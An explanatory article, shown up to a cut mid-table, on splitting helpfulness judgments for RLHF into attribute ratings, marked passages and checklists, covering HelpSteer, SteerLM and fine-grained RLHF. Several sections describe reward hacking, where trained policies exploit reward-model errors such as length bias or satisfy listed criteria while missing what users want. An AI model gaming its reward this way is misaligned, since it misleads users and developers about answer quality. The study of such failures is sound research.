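# Splitting helpfulness into attribute ratings, marked passages and checklists

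## What does it mean to split helpfulness into parts?

An AI assistant is a language model trained to answer requests. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model does little more than continue the prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in later stages, called post-training, much of which depends on judgments of how good the model's answers are.

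Developers can collect each judgment of helpfulness as a single verdict on the whole answer, or split it into ratings of fixed qualities, marks on faulty passages, or answers to a list of yes/no questions written for the request. The choice affects what the model is trained to produce and how closely that matches what the user wanted.

### How judgments train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from the model. Each ranking yielded from six pairs (for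 four responses) to 36 pairs (for nine), with a winner and a loser in each pair.

The pairs train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training rests on a simple assumption about how the numbers relate to people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, people should prefer A half the time, and if A scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as well as they can, but the formula doesn't include people's reasons for those choices.

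In the last step the policy, which is the model under training, answers new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that Ouyang and colleagues raise is the score minus a penalty:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely response y to prompt x is under the current policy with how likely it is under the model that training started from, and β sets the weight of the penalty for the difference. Without this penalty, a policy trained to maximize the score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". In many later systems, a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade responses, replaces the contractors or the reward model.

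Several algorithms can make this adjustment. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes better-than-expected responses more likely but clips its objective so that moving the policy far in one step brings no extra gain. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and favours each according to how far it scores above the group's average. DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without reinforcement learning.

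Scoring each response with a single number works fairly well, and any case for splitting that judgment into parts has to take this into account. InstructGPT was trained this way, and contractors preferred its largest model to GPT-3 of the same size in about 85 percent of comparisons.

### What one number leaves out

Suppose a tenant asks a model, "Write a short email asking my landlord to return my deposit." The model writes six polished paragraphs that open courteously, explain at some length what deposits are for, ask for the money, and warn the landlord that section 14 of the "Deposit Restitution Act" gives him ten days to pay. No such act exists. A contractor rating the email likes the prose, finds it a little long, doesn't look up the act, and gives it 5 out of 7.

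That 5 is an overall score, a single judgment of the whole response. It gives the courteous opening and the false legal claim the same credit. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a preference between two long texts does not show which part of the preferred text people liked, or what kind of error made the other one lose. Training adds to the problem because the usual PPO set-up assigns the whole reward to the last token of the response and zero to every earlier token, so the algorithm has to infer from many examples which words led to the reward.

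People also find such comparisons hard. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators struggled to compare texts reliably when the texts mixed different kinds of fault. It is hard to say, for example, whether an email with an invented law is worse than an honest one that insults the landlord. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely taste and some is oversight, but a ranking alone doesn't show which is which. The score also depends on what the developers told the contractors to prioritise. Ouyang and colleagues had them favour helpfulness when judging responses for training, then truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The deposit email could do well under the first instruction and badly under the second.

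A single score can also reward the wrong thing. The best-documented case is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared responses of similar length, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained. On a set of technical questions, 53 percent remained, so the dependence on length varies considerably with the data. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent for the policy trained with the real reward model.

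The result calls for caution because the win rates come from language models rather than human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that these models have a length bias of their own. The length-only policy also averaged just 118 tokens on WebGPT, so padding alone cannot explain its success. Even so, a reward model that barely outperforms a measure of length has learned little about substance.

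Newer reward models still have this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects reports from 2020 to 2026 of reward models whose scores follow length independently of content. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO against a reward model from 2025. Its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test of chat quality that they ran without correcting for length. On AlpacaEval, a similar test where they did correct for length, its win rate fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. The larger Qwen3-8B gained on both tests, so longer answers are not always padded. But when Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for long responses, the smaller model reached 44.1 on AlpacaEval with 859 tokens, which suggests that most of the extra text did not help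 the reader.

Developers can't simply subtract length from the score, because the right length depends on what the person asking wants. A tenant might want a short email, and a student might want a full derivation. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with two corrections of roughly this kind. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

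### Stated and implicit intent

Ouyang and colleagues set out to make models act on the user's intention, which they divide into stated and implicit intent. Stated intent is what the user puts into words. The tenant stated four requirements: the text should be an email, be addressed to the landlord, be short, and ask for the deposit. Implicit intent is what the user wants without saying so. The tenant presumably wants no made-up laws, a tone that leaves the landlord willing to pay, and a text that is ready to send after filling in a name and an amount. The line between the two is not sharp, since the tenant asked for a short email but left the reader to guess how short.

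OpenAI's contractors had to do that guessing. OpenAI instructed them to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and to consider unstated matters such as truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the contractors were not the users, so a contractor could misread what a user meant. That weakness affects every method in which one person judges an answer to another's request, whether or not the judgment is split into parts.

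An overall score has one advantage with implicit intent. Someone who reads the whole email can react to anything in it, including a fault that nobody thought to ask about. But the reader may instead miss the fault, as the contractor missed the act, and the score doesn't show which happened.

### Three ways to split the judgment

The table sets out four records that careful judges might make of the deposit email. All the entries are invented.

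| Form of judgment | Record for the deposit email | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 5 out of 7 | Why it is 5 |
| Attribute ratings, 0 to 4 | Correctness 1, coherence 4, complexity 2, verbosity 4 | Where the error is; whether this much detail suits the request |
| Marked passages | Sentence citing the act: false. Paragraphs on what deposits are for: irrelevant | Whether the email as a whole would persuade the landlord |
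| Checklist | Is it an email to the landlord? Yes. Does it ask for the deposit? Yes. Is it short? No | Anything not on the list, here the invented act |

An attribute rating scores one quality of a response, and the judge rates the same qualities for every request. The attributes in the table come from HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the dataset, described in *HELPSTEER*, because existing preference data did not specify what made one response more helpful than another. A correctness of 1 indicates that something in the email is false, which the 5 did not. The verbosity of 4 is harder to use. It means the email contains a lot of detail, which is a fault in a short email but might be a virtue in a legal brief.

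Span feedback attaches a judgment to a particular stretch of text, much as an editor marks up a draft. The fine-grained RLHF of Wu and colleagues is one example. This lets a rater mark a false sentence without faulting the good ones around it. But some faults can't be tied to one passage. A stiff tone may run through the whole response, and missing information, such as a forwarding address, leaves no text to mark.

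A checklist is a list of criteria for one particular instruction, usually yes/no questions, and many papers call it a rubric. Unlike fixed attributes, the questions depend on the request, so a request for a poem would produce quite different ones. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which trains a model on such lists, defines a checklist so that a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. A list meets this definition only if it is complete. The list in the table covers only what the tenant stated, so a shortened email that still cited the act would pass every item. Adding the question "Does the email cite only real laws?" would catch the problem, but whoever writes the list has to think of it beforehand. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, has a separate class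 for criteria like this one, which cover what users expect but never state.

Earlier methods used the same list of principles for every request. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice. They asked raters about each rule separately and also collected overall preferences. They did not intend the rules to be complete. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in the same year, a model judged responses against written principles. Chen and colleagues count this method among the first steps from tacit standards to explicit criteria.

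### Two hypotheses

All of these methods split helpfulness into parts in the hope of making intent easier to judge. Whether a sentence cites a real law is a narrower question than how good an email is, so a judge has less to weigh and is less likely to be swayed by fluent prose. If the hypothesis is right, judges who work with parts should agree more often with one another and with the users who made the requests. Models trained on the parts should also win when people compare whole responses blind.

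Splitting helpfulness into parts risks replacing intent with what can be listed. Whoever chooses the parts will tend to choose things that are easy to name and check, such as a greeting, a word limit or the mention of a date. A policy trained on them could then learn to write emails that satisfy every criterion and still annoy the landlord. This would be reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. In an experiment, scores on the parts would rise during training while people's judgments of the whole did not improve.

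The two hypotheses could both be true. Splitting helpfulness into parts might make a response better at meeting the needs the tenant stated but worse at meeting the ones the tenant left unstated. A test that checks only stated requirements would then show the improvement but not the harm.

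## What do ratings of correctness, coherence and verbosity capture?

The deposit email's attribute ratings use the scales from NVIDIA's HelpSteer, a dataset of 37,120 responses, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues collected 10,459 prompts, about half from the data vendor Scale AI and half from templates, and had an in-house model with 43 billion parameters answer each one four times. About 200 annotators in the United States then rated the answers, after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. A single annotator scored each response, without comparing it with the other answers to the same prompt. Skipping comparisons keeps the work manageable, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

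Wang and colleagues chose the attributes because of faults in earlier models. In previous work with Open Assistant, a dataset built by volunteers, they had found that some responses were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. The four scales other than helpfulness match these faults. They may not cover everything users care about, and Wang and colleagues call the set "not exhaustive".

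### What annotators rate

The guidelines for annotators define each scale and describe every level on it.

| Attribute | What the annotator judges | What a 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is as a whole | It fully matches the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and the response covers everything the instruction requires | Nothing is false, no necessary detail is missing, and the task is done |
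| Coherence | Whether the response is clear, consistent and free of repetition | It is perfectly clear throughout |
| Complexity | How advanced the vocabulary and sentences are | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed the response is, given the request | It is particularly lengthy for what the prompt asked |

Two of the five attributes, helpfulness and correctness, include instruction following, though none is called that. Helpfulness is effectively an overall score, and its lowest rating is for a response that "completely missed the essence of what the user wanted". Correctness combines two judgments, whether the statements are true and whether the response does what the prompt asked.

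A worked example in the guidelines shows that a response can match its source and still score low for correctness. The prompt gives a paragraph about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary. One response only copies the paragraph's opening sentence. Nothing in it contradicts the paragraph, but the guidelines give it a 1 for correctness, presumably because it is not a summary. It gets 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence. So the deposit email's 1 for correctness might mean that it cited an invented law, or that it never asked for the money. Another response in the same example gets a 4 for correctness despite a small invention. It cites "prolonged exposure" to screens as a cause, which is not in the paragraph.

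High ratings for complexity and verbosity aren't inherently better or worse than low ones. A response rated 4 for complexity suits a physicist but would baffle a child. Annotators rate verbosity against what the user probably expects, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. Verbosity ratings therefore reflect some of the user's implicit intent, but a 4 can mean either "rich and insightful detail" or repetition. No scale measures tone directly, though a change of tone partway through a response can make it less coherent.

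### How far the parts explain the whole

Wang and colleagues used Pearson's correlation to measure how closely each attribute follows helpfulness. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation with helpfulness was 0.85 for correctness and 0.63 for coherence, but only 0.26 for verbosity and 0.24 for complexity. They also fitted a regression that predicts helpfulness from a weighted sum of the four attributes, which accounted for 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness ratings, a measure of how much the ratings differ between responses.

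Correctness accounts for almost all of the variance in helpfulness ratings that the four attributes explain. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525, and squaring that gives the share of variance it explains by itself, 72.7 percent. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity to the prediction raises the share by about 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that all four contributions are statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution would be.

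Some of the other 27 percent must be noise, since a single annotator rated each response and a different one might have chosen a 3 instead of a 2. Some may come from qualities that have no scale, such as tone or the layout the user wanted. The regression also gives each attribute the same weight for every request, so it can't account for a medium amount of detail being best, or for brevity mattering more for some prompts than others.

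An example from the guidelines of the follow-up dataset, HelpSteer2, shows this last problem. A user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3, though both get full marks for correctness and coherence. The extra words lower the helpfulness rating by a point here, but they might raise it if the user had asked for an explanation of photosynthesis. Without repeated ratings of the same responses, nobody can tell how much of the 27 percent is noise and how much reflects a real preference that the four scales leave out.

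### Agreement between annotators

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, addressed the noise by having at least three people rate each response. If the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. About 1,000 annotators took part. More than 95 percent of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The final dataset has 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts, and the two usually came from different models.

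To measure agreement, Wang and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the gaps between two annotators' ratings with the gaps that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared gap between the two ratings}}{\text{mean squared gap expected by chance}}$$

"By chance" means that each annotator gives the same mix of ratings but assigns them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Squaring the gaps makes a disagreement between 0 and 4 count sixteen times as much as one between 3 and 4. If two annotators use all five levels equally often, chance alone would produce a mean squared gap of 4. If their actual mean squared gap is 1, kappa is 0.75.

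| Attribute | Kappa at first | Kappa in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Coherence may have a low kappa because its scores cluster near the top of the scale, even if annotators found it no harder to judge. The average response scored 3.64 out of 4, so two scores paired at random would also be close, and even slight disagreements between annotators lower kappa. Judging from the published spread of the scores, two annotators were probably no further apart on coherence than on helpfulness. But a reward model can learn little from a scale on which almost every response scores 3 or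 4.

Kappa rose because the instructions improved and because the ratings were filtered for agreement. NVIDIA and Scale AI settled how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as unclear prompts. When five people rated a response, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another. Scale AI also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, and a final filter dropped responses whose remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The filtering excluded about half of the annotations from the dataset.

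This kind of selection raises agreement whatever the annotators think. If five people rate the helpfulness of the deposit email 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, the procedure keeps 3, 4 and 4 and drops the ratings from the two people who noticed the invented law. The email then enters the dataset as a good one on which everyone nearly agrees. Averaging the remaining ratings may still give a cleaner signal for training, which was the purpose. But the 0.791 measures agreement among annotators who had passed screening, using only ratings that survived the filters, so it is weak evidence of how far ordinary readers would agree.

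A later NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), shows more directly how selection can raise measured agreement without any annotator changing a judgment. Annotators compared the two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and said which was better and by how much. Kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs on which these still differed widely. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average was near zero.

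The discarded cases matter for implicit intent, because two careful readers can disagree when they guess differently about what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues recognised this in building HelpSteer2 and set their disagreement threshold at two points partly because differences can reflect real preferences. Even so, the prompts with the least obvious intent are probably the most likely to be discarded.

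### Why correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide

In HelpSteer2, correctness has a correlation of 0.943 with helpfulness, so it alone explains 89 percent of the variance in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that once stronger models write coherently almost every time, factual accuracy decides which response is more helpful. Consistent with this, when they used DPO to train a model on pairs selected only by helpfulness, its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy, rose from 0.603 to 0.632.

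The halo effect, named by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920, could produce the same correlation. A rater forms one general impression of a person or piece of work and lets it influence each rating. In HelpSteer2 the same annotator fills in all the scales, so someone who likes a response may mark it up for correctness without checking its facts. The effect of the last filter fits this explanation. It removed responses based only on their helpfulness ratings, yet kappa for correctness rose almost as much as kappa for helpfulness (by 0.078 and 0.085), compared with about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Annotators who disagreed about how helpful a response was generally disagreed about how correct it was too.

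The other attributes offer only a weak check on the halo effect. A favourable general impression should raise coherence ratings too, yet coherence correlates only 0.498 with helpfulness. However, most coherence ratings are near the top of the scale, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. Higher complexity or verbosity is not inherently better or worse, so a favourable impression has no clear direction in which to shift those ratings, and their low correlations with helpfulness are not evidence for or against a halo effect.

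A simpler explanation is that the definitions of correctness and helpfulness overlap. Correctness requires the response to do the task and leave out nothing necessary, which covers most of what makes an answer helpful. HelpSteer2's guidelines call the scale "Correctness/Completeness". Ratings of correctness and helpfulness would therefore correlate strongly even if every annotator were careful and showed no halo effect.

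Of the three explanations, the overlap in definitions has the most direct support because it is written in the guidelines. The halo effect may also contribute. Factual accuracy surely matters too, but we can't tell how much from the 0.943 correlation, because the correctness scale combines accuracy with completeness. A better test would have different people rate each attribute, which would remove the halo effect and leave the overlap. HelpSteer2's annotators also ticked separate boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information. Comparing those boxes with the helpfulness ratings would separate accuracy from completeness.

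The five ratings therefore provide less than five separate pieces of information for training, because helpfulness and correctness are close to a single overall judgment and coherence rarely varies much. Complexity and verbosity describe style. Verbosity hardly correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, whose annotators did not favour long answers much, so a reward model trained on their ratings is less likely to learn the length bias described earlier.

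### SteerLM

NVIDIA collected HelpSteer for a training method that keeps the attributes separate to the end. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *SteerLM* as an alternative to RLHF that needs no reinforcement learning and lets users choose the qualities of a response. The original version used seven labels from Open Assistant, including quality, humour and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9.

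1. A model learns to predict attributes. Given a prompt and a response, it writes out their values as a line of text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
2. This model labels other conversations, including datasets that came without attribute ratings. It also evens out differences between strict and lenient annotators.
3. A second model learns to write responses from a prompt together with the attribute values. It trains on bad responses as well as good ones, and so learns what a response with a quality of 2 looks like.
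4. The second model answers prompts with quality set to 9. The first model labels these answers with the values they actually achieved, and the second model trains on them again.

When using the trained model, the developer or user puts the desired attribute values in the prompt. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's software for such training, gives the example "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0" for HelpSteer's scales.

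Steps 1 and 3 use the same three ingredients in opposite directions. With x for the prompt, y for the response and v for the line of attribute values, the quantities that training reduces are:

$$L_1 = -\sum_t \log P(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t}) \qquad\qquad L_3 = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Each sum runs over the tokens the model has to produce. The first trains the model to predict the ratings from the response, and the second trains it to predict the response from the ratings. Both are ordinary next-token prediction, so the training uses no reward.

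Dong and colleagues tested a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model on 80 prompts. With GPT-4 as judge, it scored 104.2 percent of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Twelve human annotators also preferred it, with an expected win rate of 59 percent, although the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped. Its answers averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT's 1,193, and this extra length may have raised its score from GPT-4. A model trained on the same conversations without attribute labels reached only 79.7 percent of ChatGPT's score, and adding the human labels raised this to 96.2 percent. Dong and colleagues credit this rise mainly to the quality label. Because that label is itself an overall score, the largest gain in their experiment is weak evidence for splitting the judgment into attributes.

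The attribute values did control the model's style, but sometimes clumsily. Asked to "Tell me a joke", the model told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any jokes. The attribute value had overridden the user's request. Dong and colleagues think this could be useful in chatbots that must stay formal, but it also shows the risk of fixing a value regardless of what the user asks for.

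### What HelpSteer's attributes did in training

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, using both HelpSteer and Open Assistant. They dropped the fourth step because it brought little improvement. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, their model reached 7.54. The same base model scored 7.21 after RLHF on a public preference dataset and 6.29 after simple imitation. In blind comparisons, 12 volunteers preferred the SteerLM model to the RLHF model 62.9 percent of the time. But the RLHF model was trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using attributes from the effect of better annotations.

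A more informative experiment left out one attribute at a time. The MT-Bench score fell in every case, and it fell furthest, to 6.92, without correctness. Wang and colleagues conclude that all five attributes contribute and that each one improves the quality it describes. The results support this for the two style attributes, since leaving out verbosity gave the shortest responses and leaving out complexity gave the simplest language.

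The evidence for correctness is much less clear. Leaving it out lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.547, but leaving out coherence or complexity lowered it to about 0.538, and leaving out verbosity lowered it to 0.522. On MT-Bench, the losses from leaving out each of the five attributes separately total 2.29 points, yet leaving out all five together lowered the score by only 0.64. If each attribute made its own contribution, leaving out all five should have lowered the score far more than leaving out one. The table gives a single score for each variant and no margin of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

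The model also needed values for its attributes when it answered the test questions. Wang and colleagues set verbosity and complexity to 4 for every request. For HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long, the researchers found that 2 worked better for both, and they again used one setting for every request. A user can adjust verbosity, which in HelpSteer's demonstration changed the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. But the user then has to state a length preference that a good assistant would infer.

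### SteerLM 2.0

Nothing in the original method ensures that a response has the qualities requested. A model told to write with correctness 4 has learned to imitate responses with that label, but nobody checks whether it succeeds. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues therefore introduced SteerLM 2.0, which uses the attribute predictor to correct the model that writes the responses. It rests on Bayes' rule:

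$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

The left side is the ideal SteerLM model, which gives the probability of response y for prompt x and requested attribute values a. The right side multiplies two probabilities that NVIDIA already had. P(y | x) is how likely an ordinary assistant model is to write the response, and P(a | x, y) is how likely the response is to deserve the requested ratings. A good candidate must score well on both, so a fluent email that cites an invented law should score lower than one that is fluent and accurate, provided that the predictor detects the invention.

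The predictor outputs a single number for each attribute, such as 3.2, whereas the formula needs a probability for each rating from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues spread the number out with a beta distribution, a curve over a fixed range, whose width they matched to their data. A second difficulty is that nobody can list every possible response. They sampled ten responses per prompt from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and gave each a weight:

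$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\, P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

Dividing by Q′ corrects for the old model producing some responses more often than others. Training then scales the weights to add up to 1 and compares each with the share that the current model gives the same response. For example, if the predictor gives three sample emails to the landlord probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of earning the requested ratings, and the other terms are equal, those probabilities are also the weights. The current model's share starts at one third for each email, so training at first pushes the first email up by 0.27 and the other two down by 0.03 and 0.23.

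Wang and colleagues compared SteerLM 2.0 with DPO and PPO, starting each method from the pretrained model Llama 3 70B. The first row of the table shows a model trained only to imitate example answers.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
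| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

No method won on all four tests. SteerLM 2.0 came first on MT-Bench, DPO on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval, where its lead over plain imitation was well within the margin of error. Only SteerLM kept the attributes separate during training. PPO and the repeated rounds of DPO used a weighted sum of three attributes, which the paper calls "goodness". If separate attributes were a large advantage, SteerLM should have come first on more than one test.

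Its one success does bear on stated intent, since MT-Bench questions often contain several requirements, such as a summary in three bullet points without verbs. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to training on ten similar responses per prompt, which lets the model learn from small differences between them. A method with a single overall score could use ten responses in the same way. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so it is the least independent of the four tests.

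*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM, which differed from NVIDIA's in several details, moved far from the starting model and produced text to which a language model assigned very low probability. A model trained with DPO stayed much closer to the starting model. *Steerable by Design* (2026) nevertheless includes a baseline that places attribute levels in the prompt, as SteerLM does.

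### From fixed scales to written comments

NVIDIA's next experiment weakened the case for rating five attributes. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five attributes and another to predict helpfulness alone. They tested both on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better response in each of 2,985 pairs. The helpfulness model scored slightly higher overall, 93.0 to 92.4, but the five-attribute model led on difficult chat questions, 85.5 to 84.2. The additional ratings did not improve overall accuracy, though they partly explained a score, since a developer could see that a response was, for example, verbose but simple.

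The new preferences also captured differences that the five-point helpfulness scale was too coarse to record. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. The best reward model in the study was trained first to predict helpfulness ratings and then on the preferences, and it scored 94.1.

The guidelines for these comparisons treat instruction following as a separate criterion and put it first, ahead of correctness, formatting and clarity. They also mention implicit requirements. In their example, a user requests a five-day itinerary for Portugal "that focuses on surfing", and annotators should check the length, the country and the amount of surfing. The user stated all of these, so the example illustrates careful reading of a request more than unstated wants. The rule that annotators should prefer the shorter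 of two otherwise equal answers comes closer to addressing implicit intent.

Annotators also wrote a few sentences to justify each preference. Wang and colleagues trained models to write such a justification before naming the better response. These models scored at most 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model trained to name the better response alone. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show that reasons are useless, because the dataset was small and the comments followed no fixed form.

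UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that later serves as a baseline for checklist training, obtains attribute ratings more cheaply by using GPT-4. Wang and colleagues describe it as 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, with a short reason for each rating. It therefore rates instruction following and truthfulness separately, while HelpSteer's correctness rating combines them. It is also about twelve times the size of HelpSteer2. The drawback is that the ratings reflect GPT-4's standards for a good answer. In the original HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues objected that nobody had checked such ratings against human judgment, and that OpenAI's terms restricted their use for training competing models. Many users of UltraFeedback averaged the four ratings back into a single score to choose a preferred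 response.

In 2025 NVIDIA moved further away from fixed scales. HelpSteer3 collected written feedback on responses, along with edits that used the feedback to improve them. HelpSteer3-Preference collected human preferences on more kinds of tasks and in more languages. A method called binary flexible feedback then turned written comments into a new kind of training signal. A language model extracts principles from these comments and records whether the response satisfies each one, for instance "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". A reward model learns to give these yes/no answers.

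Like checklist items, the principles can vary from one response to the next, but they come from comments an annotator makes after reading the response. Someone writes a checklist from the instruction alone, before seeing the response. The annotator can therefore object to a law the model invented, even if no one thought to put that on a checklist. If the annotator misses the invented law, though, no principle about it will enter the data.

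## What does marking the faulty passage add?

NVIDIA's reward model extracts principles from written comments and applies them to the response as a whole. A "no" for accuracy means something in the deposit email is false, but it doesn't show that the error is in the sentence that cites the act. Fine-grained RLHF, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, attaches the penalty to the faulty passage.

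Wu and colleagues tested it mainly on answering questions from Wikipedia passages. Many of the questions are ambiguous. Someone who asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, for example, needs to hear about both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him that year. They first trained T5-large, a Google model with about 770 million parameters, to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. The trained model then wrote one answer to each of about 3,350 further questions, and fifteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked the faults in those answers. The resulting dataset is called QA-Feedback.

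### What annotators mark

| Fault | What the annotator marks | Unit that receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | The faulty words | Sub-sentence, ending at a comma, semicolon or full stop |
| False or unverifiable statement | The faulty words | Sentence |
| Missing information | The sentence in the Wikipedia passages that contains it | Whole answer |

Each stretch of text gets only one label, and relevance comes first, so a statement that is both false and irrelevant is marked only as irrelevant. After marking the faults, the worker corrects the answer.

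Two workers marked the same 300 answers, and they rarely agreed on where a fault began and ended. In the deposit email, one person might mark only the name of the invented act and another the entire sentence, though both have found the same fault. Wu and colleagues therefore moved from exact spans to the fixed units in the table. Workers agreed on 83 percent of sub-sentences, 92 percent of sentences and, for completeness, 85 percent of whole answers. Unlike the kappas reported for HelpSteer, these percentages don't correct for chance agreement. Since 75 percent of answers were incomplete, two workers who each gave that label to a random 75 percent of answers would agree 62.5 percent of the time.

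For comparison, the same workers also gave ordinary preferences. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but in that time a worker either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in six pairs.

### The combined reward

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The relevance model gives every sub-sentence +1 if it finds no fault and −1 if it finds one. The factual model does the same for every sentence, and it also reads the Wikipedia passages. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single number, which need not be +1 or −1. Each reward lands on the last token of the unit it judges. The reward for the token at position t is:

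$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{start}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, K | The number of a reward model, and how many there are (three here) |
| j, L_k | The number of a segment, and how many segments model k divides the answer into |
| T_j^k | The position of the last token in segment j |
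| 𝟙(…) | 1 if the statement in brackets is true, otherwise 0 |
| w_k | The weight of reward model k |
| R_k(x, y, j) | The score from model k for segment j of answer y to prompt x |
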